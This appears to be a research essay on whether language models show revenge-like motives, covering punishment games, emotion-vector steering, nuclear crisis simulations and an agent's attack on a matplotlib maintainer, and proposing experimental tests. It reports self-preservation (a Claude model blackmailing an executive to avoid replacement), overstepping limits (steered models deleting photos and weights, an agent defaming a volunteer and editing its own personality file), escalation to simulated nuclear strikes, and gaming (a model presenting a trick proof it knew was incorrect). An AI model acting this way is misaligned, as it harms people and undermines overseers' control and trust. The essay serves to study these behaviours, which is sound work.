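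Suppose 10 of 100 punishing agents are vengeful, and a judge that reads about an offence attributes revenge 70% of the time, whatever the agent's motive. It would label 70 agents vengeful, and on average only 7 of those labels would be correct. An experimenter could measure such errors by writing simple programs that punish for known reasons, such as one that punishes only when another round is possible and one that punishes every cheat. The judge would read transcripts of both, with and without the offence. Newer models need the same check, because in Wu and Shi's survey four recent Claude models, including Fable 5.1, also rated intent to harm lower than people did.

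### Anger and the loss of leverage

Anthropic's research on emotion concepts includes a result that looks more like revenge. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories to find a characteristic pattern, or emotion vector, for each emotion. The vectors responded to more than emotional words. For example, when a user described taking larger and larger doses of a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

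In one test, an early, unreleased version of the model played an email assistant called Alex. The company's emails showed that an executive was about to replace Alex with another AI system, and that he was having an affair. The model used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of scenarios like this one. A moderate increase in the "angry" vector made blackmail more common. With a large increase, the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead of using it for blackmail.

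Blackmail is a strategic threat that works only while the secret stays hidden. By revealing the affair, the model harmed the executive but gave up its leverage over him. In the earlier formula, this could reflect a rise in θ, the weight on harming a wrongdoer, large enough to outweigh the threat's strategic value. Of the published results about models' internal states, this one comes closest to showing a switch from strategy to revenge.

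Other explanations are possible. Strong steering can disrupt a model's planning, so it may have lost sight of why the secret was useful. It may also have expected the scandal to get the executive dismissed before he could replace Alex, which would make the disclosure strategic. It also isn't clear that the executive had wronged Alex. An experimenter could test for revenge by strengthening anger in a version of the scenario where someone else had ordered the replacement and the executive had only the affair to hide. A vengeful model should then leave him alone, but one that steering had made generally destructive might still expose him.

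Lost inhibition may also explain some of the effect. Anthropic found that weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, as though it had removed the model's hesitation. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, describe an even clearer case of harm without a grievance. They found a direction associated with pain in several downloadable models and strengthened it in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. The models then chose buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering.

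The models made these choices even when pressing the button gained them nothing. In a forced choice between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, the steered 32-billion-parameter model chose the harmful one 94% of the time. It still answered factual questions as accurately as before, so the steering had not simply broken it. But the user had done nothing wrong, and revenge could hardly explain why the models also deleted themselves. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the steering mainly disrupted the models' usual avoidance of harm. Steering Claude towards strong anger could have the same effect, so if a steered model does harm that gains it nothing, that is not enough to show revenge.

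### What the internal patterns stand for

An emotion vector may not represent the model's own emotion. Anthropic found that the vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the current text. The "desperate" vector became active when the model read the executive's pleas to keep his affair quiet, and again when the model was deciding to blackmail him. An active "angry" vector in a game might therefore reflect anger the model predicts in its partner. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that the patterns for a speaker's own emotions overlap with those from stories about other people, and treats the findings as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions.

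Anger can also be about harm to others. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked for help getting young people on low incomes to spend more, and the "angry" vector was active throughout the model's reasoning, although nobody had wronged the model. A person in that position might feel indignant on the young people's behalf, which would fit norm enforcement better than revenge.

A more basic objection is that the vectors may represent situations rather than emotions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that Anthropic derived them from stories, where certain emotions usually accompany certain circumstances. The "desperate" vector might represent having few options left, and strengthening it might lead the model to do what characters in that position usually do. Peiris draws on Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.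 In one, the model repeatedly failed to prove something that could not be proved, and activation of its "desperate" vector rose. It fell when the model settled on a trick that made the problem trivial, and activation of the vectors for hope and satisfaction rose as the model presented the incorrect proof.

Peiris thinks this sequence is easier to explain if the vectors track the model's situation, because the model had achieved nothing to be satisfied about. This argument is suggestive but not decisive, since people also feel relieved when they find a way to cheat. Peiris's other evidence is stronger. In tests of destructive behaviour, strengthening negative emotions such as paranoia made the model more careful, but so did strengthening perfectionism, which is a personality trait and not an emotion. Perhaps both made the model treat the situation as risky.

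This objection is especially serious for revenge. The "angry" vector may partly represent the fact that someone has cheated, which both strategic and vengeful players respond to. If strengthening the vector made a model punish more, it might only have made the offence more prominent, and a strategic player could punish more for the same reason. To distinguish the two motives, an experimenter would have to steer the model in games with open and with hidden punishment. If steering increased only open punishment, the model would still be punishing strategically. If it also increased hidden punishment of cheats, but not harm to innocent partners, that would be good evidence that anger can produce a revenge-like motive.

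### Designing better internal tests

A probe can show that a model's internal activity contains information about a motive, but not that the model uses this information, which a steering experiment can test. Wu and Shi's probe for intent to harm detected the motive accurately, but steering the model along the probe's direction hardly changed its ratings, and larger changes along that direction stopped it from giving a rating at all. Wu and Shi could change the ratings only by steering with the difference between the model's average activity on two sets of texts. A low probe reading is also inconclusive, because the model may represent the motive in a form that the probe can't detect.

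Steering can show that a pattern can change behaviour, but not that the pattern causes the behaviour under normal conditions. If strengthening a pattern associated with anger makes a model punish in secret, we know only that the model can produce revenge-like behaviour. To find out whether anger explains secret punishments the model inflicts without steering, an experimenter would have to weaken the pattern and see whether the punishments stop.

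Steering experiments also need suitable comparisons. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a LessWrong forum post, reports that strong steering towards calm eliminated blackmail while most of the model's outputs remained coherent. Random directions of equal strength destroyed the model's output. Since a model that can't write coherently can't blackmail anyone, this comparison shows that calm is less damaging than random interference, but not that calm itself reduced the blackmail. The post gives a probability of about 80% that the effect is real, but only about 50% that its interpretation is correct. Wu and Shi's random directions also destroyed the model's ability to answer. Tagliabue and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it tests pain against other unpleasant states, fear and sadness.

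None of these methods can show whether a model feels anger. They also can't replace tests of behaviour, because a revenge-like motive is by definition a pattern of choices. A model that never accepts a loss to punish in secret isn't vengeful just because an anger probe gives a high reading. A low reading also doesn't rule out a revenge-like motive if the model reliably accepts that loss, but stops when a coin flip caused the harm.

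Internal measurements could be most useful for checking what a model believes about the game. Someone who punishes in secret may wrongly expect the target to find out, and an observer often can't tell this mistake from revenge by behaviour alone. An experimenter could train one probe on texts in which a person will or won't learn of an action, and another on texts in which two people will or won't meet again, then read both just before the model decides whether to punish. If the readings indicated that the model expected the partner to find out, or to return, its punishment would probably be strategic but based on a false belief. These probes would also be easier to check than a probe for revenge, because the experimenter can change what the partner will learn and see whether the reading changes.

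## Is retaliation in crisis simulations and real incidents revenge?

In most of the games so far, a model can do little more to a cheat than take away points. In a simulated war it can launch missiles, and an agent with its own internet accounts can damage a real person's reputation. These cases look much more like revenge than anything in the prisoner's dilemma, but they are harder to interpret because nobody designed them to separate one motive from another.

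### Nuclear crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move, then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 verbal descriptions of actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war.

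Models also escalated readily in earlier simulations. Payne cites Rivera and colleagues (2024), who saw this in several models in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But a model can be aggressive without provocation, so high aggression does not show that it is retaliating.

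The models in Payne's games escalated too. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one player launched a tactical nuclear strike, meaning one on a military target, or escalated further. In 16 games, at least one went as far as threatening to destroy cities. The table shows how often each model reached these levels in its 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two.

| Model | Tactical nuclear strike or beyond | Threat to destroy cities or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
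|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it reached that level twice through simulated accidents, which occasionally raised a player's action by one to three steps. Gemini chose all-out war once, in a scenario where both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. No model ever made a concession, even a symbolic one, although eight of the 30 options were concessions.

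### Why striking back harder was good strategy

The models often justified escalation by citing a need to stay credible. In a game between two copies of Claude, one player chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes after the other had only moved nuclear weapons forward. It reasoned that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve".

This response went far beyond the provocation, but it may still have been justified strategically. After each turn, the simulation generally gave territory to the player who took the more extreme action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A player with a large enough lead won outright. Players therefore usually gained territory by answering an attack with a harsher one, even if the opponent did not back down, and lost territory if their response was milder.

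Unlike the punisher in Li and Shirado's game, a player in Payne's simulation could often gain from retaliating on the same turn. Even a player with no interest in hurting its opponent had a reason to hit back harder, so we can't tell from these choices how much weight, if any, a model put on causing harm.

The scenario instructions also gave the models reasons not to back down. In one scenario, three allies were watching and would reconsider their commitments if the leader seemed weak. In another, a declining power would face challenges from around the world if it backed down. When a model wrote about its reputation, it may have been repeating its instructions.

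Escalation rarely deterred opponents. Payne found that they de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, a category that includes threats and shows of force as well as strikes. A player who only wanted the opponent to back down should eventually have realised that escalating wasn't working. But escalation could still win territory, so a player who kept escalating may have wanted only that.

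The final turns don't separate strategy from revenge either. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in the twelve games that had a deadline. On Payne's scale, where a tactical strike is 450 and all-out war is 1,000, the median of its highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. (The deadline games also used different and often more alarming scenarios, which may explain some of the increase.) GPT-5.2 was behind on the last of fifteen turns in a contest over mineral rights. It chose a tactical strike, noting that "there is no future turn to recover", and won the game. The player with more territory at the end of that turn would win everything, so a strike was more useful then than at any other time.

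One of Gemini's statements does sound vengeful. On the last turn of another game over the minerals, it threatened to launch its missiles at the enemy's population centres and wrote that "we either win together or perish together". Payne describes players as seeing each other's statements only on the following turn, so this threat came too late to influence anyone. But the simulation required a statement on every turn, and making a useless threat is different from carrying one out.

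A test for revenge would need a turn after the result was settled. The loser would be told that it could still destroy the winner's cities, but that doing so could not change the outcome or deter anybody. None of Payne's players faced that decision. Kavka's argument about failed deterrence concerns a leader in roughly this position.

Two other features of the simulation make grudges hard to detect. Players normally saw a record of their opponent's last five turns, but serious betrayals stayed in a separate record that could affect their assessments for more than ten turns. A model that kept punishing an old deception may have been responding to this reminder. The accidental escalations could have served as a version of the coin-flip test, but the opponent never learned that they were unintended.

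### An agent attacks a volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun publicly attacked a person who had rejected its code. The agent had submitted the code to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts that is maintained by volunteers. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act through its own online accounts with little supervision.

Willison (2026), a software developer, reports on his blog that the agent's code offered a minor speed improvement in response to a request labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the submission. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

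Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires human involvement in new code and had reserved this task for beginners to practice on. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making, so they would not have accepted it from a person either. About a quarter of the online comments he saw supported the agent.

The agent then published an apology. It submitted the code, attacked Shambaugh and apologised within a 59-hour stretch of activity, according to his later account in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The attack stayed online after the apology, but the agent did not attack anyone else.

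The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" and offered Shambaugh an apology if it had harmed him. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to blog frequently about its work and its dealings with other developers. When someone commented on its code, the operator usually told it to reply without asking first.

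The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. Taken literally, one sentence of the statement means that they *did* tell the agent what to say, but the context suggests that they left out a "not". The operator says they told the agent only to "act more professional" when it reported that people were reacting badly. They have not explained why they left it running for six days after the attack.

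They also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down" if it was right. The agent was also supposed to "call things out" and not let humans or other AI systems "bully or intimidate" it, but it was not to "be an asshole" and was to prefer charm to cruelty. The agent could edit this file itself, and the operator doesn't know when some of the more combative lines appeared.

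To explain why the agent attacked Shambaugh, we first need to know whether it decided to do so itself. In the account that the AI Incident Database reprints, Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction. He thinks it researched and wrote its posts too quickly for a person to have done so by hand. He gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The operator is anonymous and could have invented their whole statement, and there are no logs of what the agent did outside GitHub, the site that hosts the code. If the operator ordered the attack, we mainly need to explain the operator's motive.

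### Pressure, revenge, character or imitation?

If the agent acted alone, it may have been trying to get its code accepted, or it may have been taking revenge. These explanations compete because they predict different behaviour in other circumstances. The personality file and the agent's training on other people's angry posts might explain where either motive came from.

The agent put the link to its attack in the discussion of its own code, where the maintainers would see it and could still change their minds, which fits an attempt at pressure. Shambaugh believes it was trying both to shame him into accepting the code and to damage his reputation. The maintainers concluded only later that they would not have accepted the code anyway, so this isn't evidence against pressure. If the agent had known that the decision was final, pressure would be a weaker explanation, although the post might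 still have warned other maintainers not to reject its work.

The agent looked into Shambaugh's background and wrote about him by name. Revenge would explain such a personal attack, but anyone trying to apply pressure would probably have chosen the same target, since he had closed the submission. The post is also weak evidence of a revenge-like motive because the agent gave up nothing that we know it valued in order to publish it.

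We can infer little about the agent's motive from its apology. A strategic agent might apologise once the attack had backfired, and a vengeful one might do so after getting even. The agent may also have been following the instruction to act more professionally, if that came before the apology. Models can also apologise without much reason, as Mistral's did in Ufeoshi and colleagues' experiment. The attack stayed online, which might suggest a lingering grudge, but the agent may never have considered removing it.

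The personality file explains the agent's defiance well. The agent had instructions not to stand down when it was right, and its code was rejected for reasons unrelated to quality. But the file contains nothing about punishing anyone, so it doesn't fully explain why the agent attacked Shambaugh himself instead of arguing against the policy. An experimenter could measure the file's influence by replaying the rejection with the same model and OpenClaw's default personality file. That would require knowing which model wrote the post, and the operator switched between several models from different companies.

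Imitation could explain the form of the attack. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* quotes Shambaugh as saying that the post described the dispute in the language of oppression. People who feel mistreated by an organisation often write such posts, and the internet text used to train models probably includes many of them. The agent also had instructions to blog about its dealings with developers, so a post about the rejection was part of its job. But people write such posts both to apply pressure and to get even, so a model that imitates them could reproduce either motive.

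It would help to know how the agent behaved after other rejections. If maintainers of other projects had rejected its code and it had written about them calmly, we could look for what was different about this case. Its private notes from before the attack would also help, although they would have the usual weaknesses of stated reasons.

The best evidence would come from restoring the agent to the moment of the rejection and changing one fact at a time:

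- **The decision can't change.** The agent learns that matplotlib is shutting down, and that no other maintainer will read its post. An agent applying pressure would have no reason to write one, but a vengeful agent would.
- **Nobody made the decision.** An automatic rule closes the submission. A vengeful agent would have nobody to punish, although it might blame whoever wrote the rule.
- **The agent has no blog.** It can harm Shambaugh only in some less familiar way, such as by giving up some of its computing time to delay his other work. An agent that was just imitating angry posts would probably not do this.

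The known facts slightly favour the view that the attack was pressure rather than revenge, because the agent put it where it could affect the decision and, as far as we know, gave up nothing to hurt Shambaugh. The personality file probably made either kind of retaliation more likely.

### Abuse in other people's quarrels

A study of insults prompted more explicit claims about revenge. Lancaster University said in a press release, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". The Euronews headline, *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* (2026), is more modest and closer to what the researchers measured.

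Tantucci and Culpeper's *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (2026) used five real arguments over parking, filmed and uploaded to YouTube. At each turn, the researchers showed ChatGPT everything the people had said so far and asked it for "the most plausible response" by one speaker to another.

They scored each turn by its insulting phrases and words, whether it addressed the other person as "you", and its length. Calling someone an idiot scored 3 points before any adjustment for length, and "you fucking idiot" scored 5. ChatGPT's turns averaged about half a point less rude than the people's. It swore less and relied more on sarcasm and other implied insults, which appeared in 27% of its turns and 9% of the people's. But it became ruder as the arguments went on, by about one point every 15 turns, and in one argument it threatened to scratch someone's car.

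This increase could come entirely from accurate prediction. Arguments like these tend to escalate, and ChatGPT always saw what the people had really said, so accurate predictions would become ruder as the argument grew worse. ChatGPT also wrote lines for every side, and nobody had insulted it. The researchers say they asked it to respond autonomously instead of reproducing human conversations, but they asked for the most plausible reply, which means predicting what a person would say.

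In one case, ChatGPT was writing lines for a woman who had joined an argument. The woman herself had said "Excuse me" and then asked the man to move, but ChatGPT had her tell him to "get a grip". When the researchers asked why, it replied that bystanders often intervene in arguments like this. That explains why a bystander might make such a remark and doesn't indicate that ChatGPT wanted to hurt the man.

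The scoring also makes it hard to tell when a reply goes beyond the provocation. A one-word reply, "No", scored −1.3 because it was short, while another speaker's 24-word turn received 2.6 points for length alone. That 3.9-point difference is larger than the score for calling someone an idiot. Tantucci and Culpeper list longer turns among the ways ChatGPT's replies became ruder, so some of the increase may reflect length more than hostility.

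Even if a model answered insults with equally harsh or harsher ones, that would be weak evidence of revenge. The model loses nothing by insulting someone, so an insult can't show that it would accept a loss to hurt them. Rudeness can also be strategic, since a sharp reply may stop the abuse. And a model that tends to copy the style of what it reads will return both abuse and compliments without wanting to harm or reward anyone.

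Quan and Chen (2025), cited by Tantucci and Culpeper, found that ChatGPT's replies to impolite prompts were less engaged than its replies to polite ones, but not clearly impolite. Withdrawing effort might be a mild form of retaliation. To test this, an experimenter could have a user insult a model and then let the model give up part of its own score to lower the user's, without the user finding out. In other runs, the model would read the same insults in a conversation between two strangers. If it gave up points only when it was the target, it would be doing more than imitating the insults' tone.

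## What else could explain excess punishment, and what test would rule it out?

Neither Payne's war games nor the matplotlib incident put a model in a position where harming someone could achieve nothing. An experimenter can create that position, but a model that still punishes there may have reasons other than revenge. Each of these rival explanations predicts a change in behaviour when the experimenter changes one feature of the game:

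- The model may have misjudged how long the game lasts or what its options pay. Questions about the rules, asked before it plays, can reveal this.
- It may be enforcing a norm. It should then punish just as readily when the cheat's victim is a stranger.
- It may dislike unequal outcomes. It should then stop when each point it gives up removes only one from the cheat.
- It may be spiteful, in which case it should punish even if nobody did anything wrong.
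- It may be carrying out a commitment. It should then stop if it announced nothing, nobody is watching and the partner could not have foreseen the punishment.
- It may be playing a role or imitating a familiar kind of story. Its behaviour should then change with the wording, the labels and the persona.
- It may have recognised a textbook game and be giving the usual answer, which a good disguise should prevent.

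All these tests can start from Li and Shirado's gift game, in which a model that has been cheated can give up 6 points to remove 30 from its partner. In the hidden, final version, the partner knows beforehand that the model might punish but never learns whether it did, and the two never meet again.

### Does the model understand the game?

Sometimes a model doesn't realise that a game is over because the experimenter hasn't told it. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects such an error in its first version. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts showed only the number of the current round. The first version still judged the models by the prediction that players who know which round is last will defect throughout. The models cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten up to the end, which was reasonable for players who might have had many rounds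 left. If they had punished a cheat in round 15, that could have been reasonable too.

Models also misread payoffs. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently tried to collect penalties instead of avoiding them when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the penalties were a tenth of their usual size. A model that made this mistake in a punishment game might count what it loses by punishing as a gain. Prompts can encourage this confusion. Han and colleagues' Arabic and Chinese prompts, for example, listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward.

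An experimenter can look for these errors by asking the model about the rules. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) did this with Meta's Llama 2 and compared how accurately the model answered under different prompts. For the hidden, final game, the model should correctly answer how many rounds remain, whether the partner will learn of a punishment, and how many points each player will have after each choice. It is best to ask in separate runs, because asking about the remaining rounds may draw the model's attention to something it would otherwise have ignored.

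A model can give correct answers and still not act on them. Teo's largest model, for example, kept contributing as usual in a round it had correctly identified as the last. The experimenter could therefore add a decision that also depends on whether the round is the last but involves no wrongdoer, such as an offer to pay 6 points now for 30 points in the next round. A model that takes the ending into account will refuse. If it refuses but still pays 6 points to punish, failure to account for the ending becomes a much weaker explanation for the punishment. Similarly, an offer to pay for a message that the partner will never receive would test whether the model takes secrecy into account.

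Recording errors can also look like deliberate punishment. When Han and colleagues' software could not interpret a model's reply after three attempts, it recorded a defection. They kept such cases to at most 2% of decisions in each collection run, but even 2% matters when an experimenter is looking for rare, useless punishments. Experimenters should record unreadable replies as missing data instead.

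### Is the model giving a textbook answer?

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, tested whether models follow the payoffs they are given or the game's usual ones. GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo made their first move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either the normal payoffs or swapped ones, where "defect" had the consequences "cooperate" normally has. A model that follows the given payoffs should change its choice when they are swapped. The table shows how often each model chose "defect", or its neutral equivalent "Y", in about 20 runs of each version in which it reasoned before answering.

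| Prompt | GPT-4o, normal payoffs | GPT-4o, swapped | Mistral-Nemo, normal payoffs | Mistral-Nemo, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Omits the name but keeps "cooperate" and "defect" | 0% | 35% | 10% | 15% |
| Calls the options X and Y and mentions no prisoners | 5% | 100% | 11% | 75% |

When the prompt named the game, both models recommended tit-for-tat and opened with "cooperate", even though the payoffs had been swapped so that "cooperate" exploited the partner. The models weren't responding to the payoffs, so their choice showed neither generosity nor selfishness. A model might likewise choose an option called "punish" without considering what it does.

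Leaving out the game's name may not stop a model from recognising it. In the second version, GPT-4o identified the prisoner's dilemma from the description. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised noughts and crosses as a game about numbers that add up to 15. The two games are equivalent because the numbers fit into a three-by-three grid in which every line has that sum. Models often identified the original game from the rules alone. Asking models whether they recognise a game isn't a reliable safeguard either, since Bin Tareaf found that their answers did not predict how they played.

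Neutral labels still help, as Ong's third version shows. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) used the colours blue and yellow for the two actions. Teo described the same costly sanction as a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment. The word "punishment" did not lower contributions compared with "deduction", and at some model sizes it produced the highest contributions of the four. That result concerns how players behave when others can punish them. To study revenge, an experimenter would compare how often models choose to punish under each label.

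A stronger test reverses the gift game so that the textbook answer fails. Paying 6 points would now *add* 30 to the cheat's total, with everything else in the prompt unchanged. A model that pays to lower the cheat's total has no reason to pay in this version, but one that has learned to respond to cheating by paying 6 points may pay anyway.

### Personas and prices

Personas can affect punishment as much as the game does. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o punished 100% of the time until the researchers gave them individual personas. The study then compared public and private punishment using agents adjusted to resemble people, so those results may depend on how the researchers described the people. A persona may also not have its intended effect. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five of Han and colleagues' models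 cooperated more after being told "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative".

The main test should therefore use no persona, and the experimenter can then repeat it in settings that the prompt doesn't call a game.

The test must also require the model to accept something it tends to avoid in order to punish, and a loss of points may not qualify. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) suggests that tedious work would be a better choice. In that study, 20 models chose between a shorter and a longer version of a task and then did the one they chose. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative.

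An experimenter could check that a model usually avoids sorting words when it has the choice, then make it sort 40 extra words each time it punishes. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the options and corrected for each model's tendency to favour one position. A punishment experiment needs the same precautions.

### What each explanation predicts

In the table, every column after the first changes one feature of the hidden, final game. "Yes" means that the model should still punish.

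| Explanation | Hidden, final game | A coin withheld the gift | 6 points remove only 6 | A stranger was the victim | The partner could not foresee punishment | Neutral wording, no persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic retaliation | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Revenge-like motive | yes | no | if strong enough | less or not at all | yes | yes |
| Spite | yes | yes | if strong enough | yes | yes | yes |
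| Dislike of inequality | yes | yes | no | yes, if the cheat is ahead | yes | yes |
| Norm enforcement | yes | no | if strong enough | yes | yes | yes |
| Commitment | yes | no | if the threat included this | if the threat covered strangers | no | yes |
| Role-play or a textbook answer | yes | possibly | possibly | possibly | possibly | no |
| Strategy, but the model thinks the game is open or continuing | yes | no | if still worthwhile | less or not at all | yes | yes |

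The last row is almost identical to the row for a revenge-like motive. A confused strategist spares a partner when a coin flip withheld the gift, because there is nothing to deter, and is less inclined to punish a cheat who harmed someone else. None of these variations can therefore replace the checks on whether the model understands the game.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an experimenter runs three versions of the gift game on one model and counts how often it punishes.

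| Version | Runs in which the model punishes |
|---|---|
| Open, repeated game | 80% |
| Hidden, final game | 35% |
| Hidden, final game in which a coin withheld the gift | 5% |

The model punishes in 5% of runs without any provocation. An offence raises the rate to 35% even when punishing is useless, so provocation alone accounts for 30 points. The rate rises another 45 points, to 80%, when punishing can affect what happens later.

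| Part of the 80 | Calculation | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points, unprovoked | 5 | spite, dislike of inequality, random choices |
| 30 points, provoked but useless | 35 − 5 | revenge-like motive, norm enforcement, commitment, role-play or a textbook answer, misunderstanding |
| 45 points, dependent on the future | 80 − 35 | mainly strategic retaliation |

Neither spite nor a simple dislike of inequality can now explain the 30 points, because both would have applied equally when the coin was responsible. But dislike of inequality might be stronger when somebody caused the gap on purpose, so the one-for-one version is still worth running. None of the other explanations has been ruled out.

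The 45-point difference could have two causes, because the hidden, final game has no further rounds and the partner never finds out about the punishment. Suppose the model punishes in 55% of games that are open but final. Then 25 points depend on further rounds and 20 depend on the partner finding out. Those 20 points may come from punishment meant to make the partner treat other people better, which is strategic, or to show the partner who got even, which isn't.

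To divide the 30 points among the possible explanations, the experimenter could remove several rival explanations at once. The new version would use neutral wording and no persona, and the partner would not have known that punishment was possible. The experimenter would then vary only who or what caused the loss and who suffered it. An onlooker would start with 50 points and the cheat would finish with 200, the same totals a cheated model faces in the gift game.

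Suppose the model punishes in 24% of runs when it is the victim, 9% when a stranger is, and 4% when the gift was withheld because of a coin flip. Norm enforcement could explain the 5 points between 4% and 9%. The other 15 points, from 9% to 24%, depend on the model being the victim. If it also buys the useless investment in 4% of runs, confusion about the ending might account for up to about 4 of those 15 points, leaving about 11 as the best evidence of a revenge-like motive.

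With 100 runs of each version, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 10 points either way. With 1,000 runs it falls to about 3, so an experimenter would need closer to 1,000 runs than 100.

These percentages describe how the model responds to changes in the game. They don't divide its individual punishments into vengeful and strategic ones, since it may have both reasons at once. They also apply only when punishing means giving up 6 points. A model with a weak revenge-like motive might never give up 6 points to punish in the hidden game, but might give up 1.

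The list of rival explanations may also be incomplete. Bin Tareaf had groups of models choose a shared name from a list of ten, and several groups agreed so quickly that they seemed not to have negotiated. He then noticed that every model had seen the names in the same order. When he shuffled the list separately for each model, five groups that had needed only 50 interactions to settle on a name needed between 75 and 129. He had not included this test in his large set of planned variations, and thought of it only after reading the transcripts.

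### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Even a perfect set of experiments could not identify an agent's motive from its behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always act the same way.

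The model in the example could therefore fit any of these descriptions:

- It wants cheats to lose points, and it plans well.
- It wants only points for itself, but whenever someone cheats it, it acts as if another round were coming.
- It wants cheats to do well, but it reliably chooses the option that harms them.
- It wants nothing, and follows a rule that happens to produce these choices.

More experiments can't eliminate the last three descriptions, because a planner can make its mistakes in exactly the situations an experimenter creates. For instance, if the model refuses the useless investment, the second description still fits if we assume the model forgets the ending only after someone has cheated it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more data wouldn't solve the problem.

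Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest description of an agent doesn't help to identify what it wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A program in which the agent wants to do exactly what it does is hardly longer than a program for the behaviour alone. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent that wants to harm cheats from one that wants to help them. They also argue, less formally, that the description most people would consider reasonable is more complicated than these odd ones, because it has to specify a person's particular biases.

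To choose between the descriptions, an observer has to make what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about wants or rationality that the behaviour cannot supply. Three would be enough to interpret the gift game:

1. If a model takes account of the ending when it invests, it also does so when it punishes.
2. Being cheated does not make it worse at planning.
3. It does not pay a price it usually avoids unless it favours something that the payment brings about.

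Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, state similar assumptions explicitly. They assume that a model's choices reflect its preferences, rather than a tendency to please people or its developer's safeguards. They then check whether models choose what they say they prefer, since agreement between independent measures is easier to explain if both measure the same thing.

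The second assumption is the easiest to doubt, because angry people often plan badly and a model trained on their writing might too. An experimenter could remind the model, just before it decides, that it will lose 6 points by punishing and that punishing cannot affect anyone's later behaviour. If the punishments stop, a planning error is the better explanation. If they continue, the second description fits only if the model also ignores reminders, which is possible but increasingly contrived.

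This problem matters for prediction, though it doesn't undermine the behavioural definition of a revenge-like motive. A reminder or better training in planning might correct a model that punishes too much because its strategic reasoning is confused, but the same training could make a vengeful model more effective.

Looking inside the agent may help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and stays in the game against Bob, who is betting confidently. She might want to win money and think, based on her cards, that she is ahead. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he is ahead. She makes the same move in both cases but through a different calculation. An observer who could read that calculation would know which she wanted, provided they also knew what each part of it represented. Anyone who measures a model's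 internal activity also has to work out what each part represents.

### Harm as a means and harm as an end

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that an experimenter can use under some assumptions. An agent intends an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he were going to receive the money anyway. But he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

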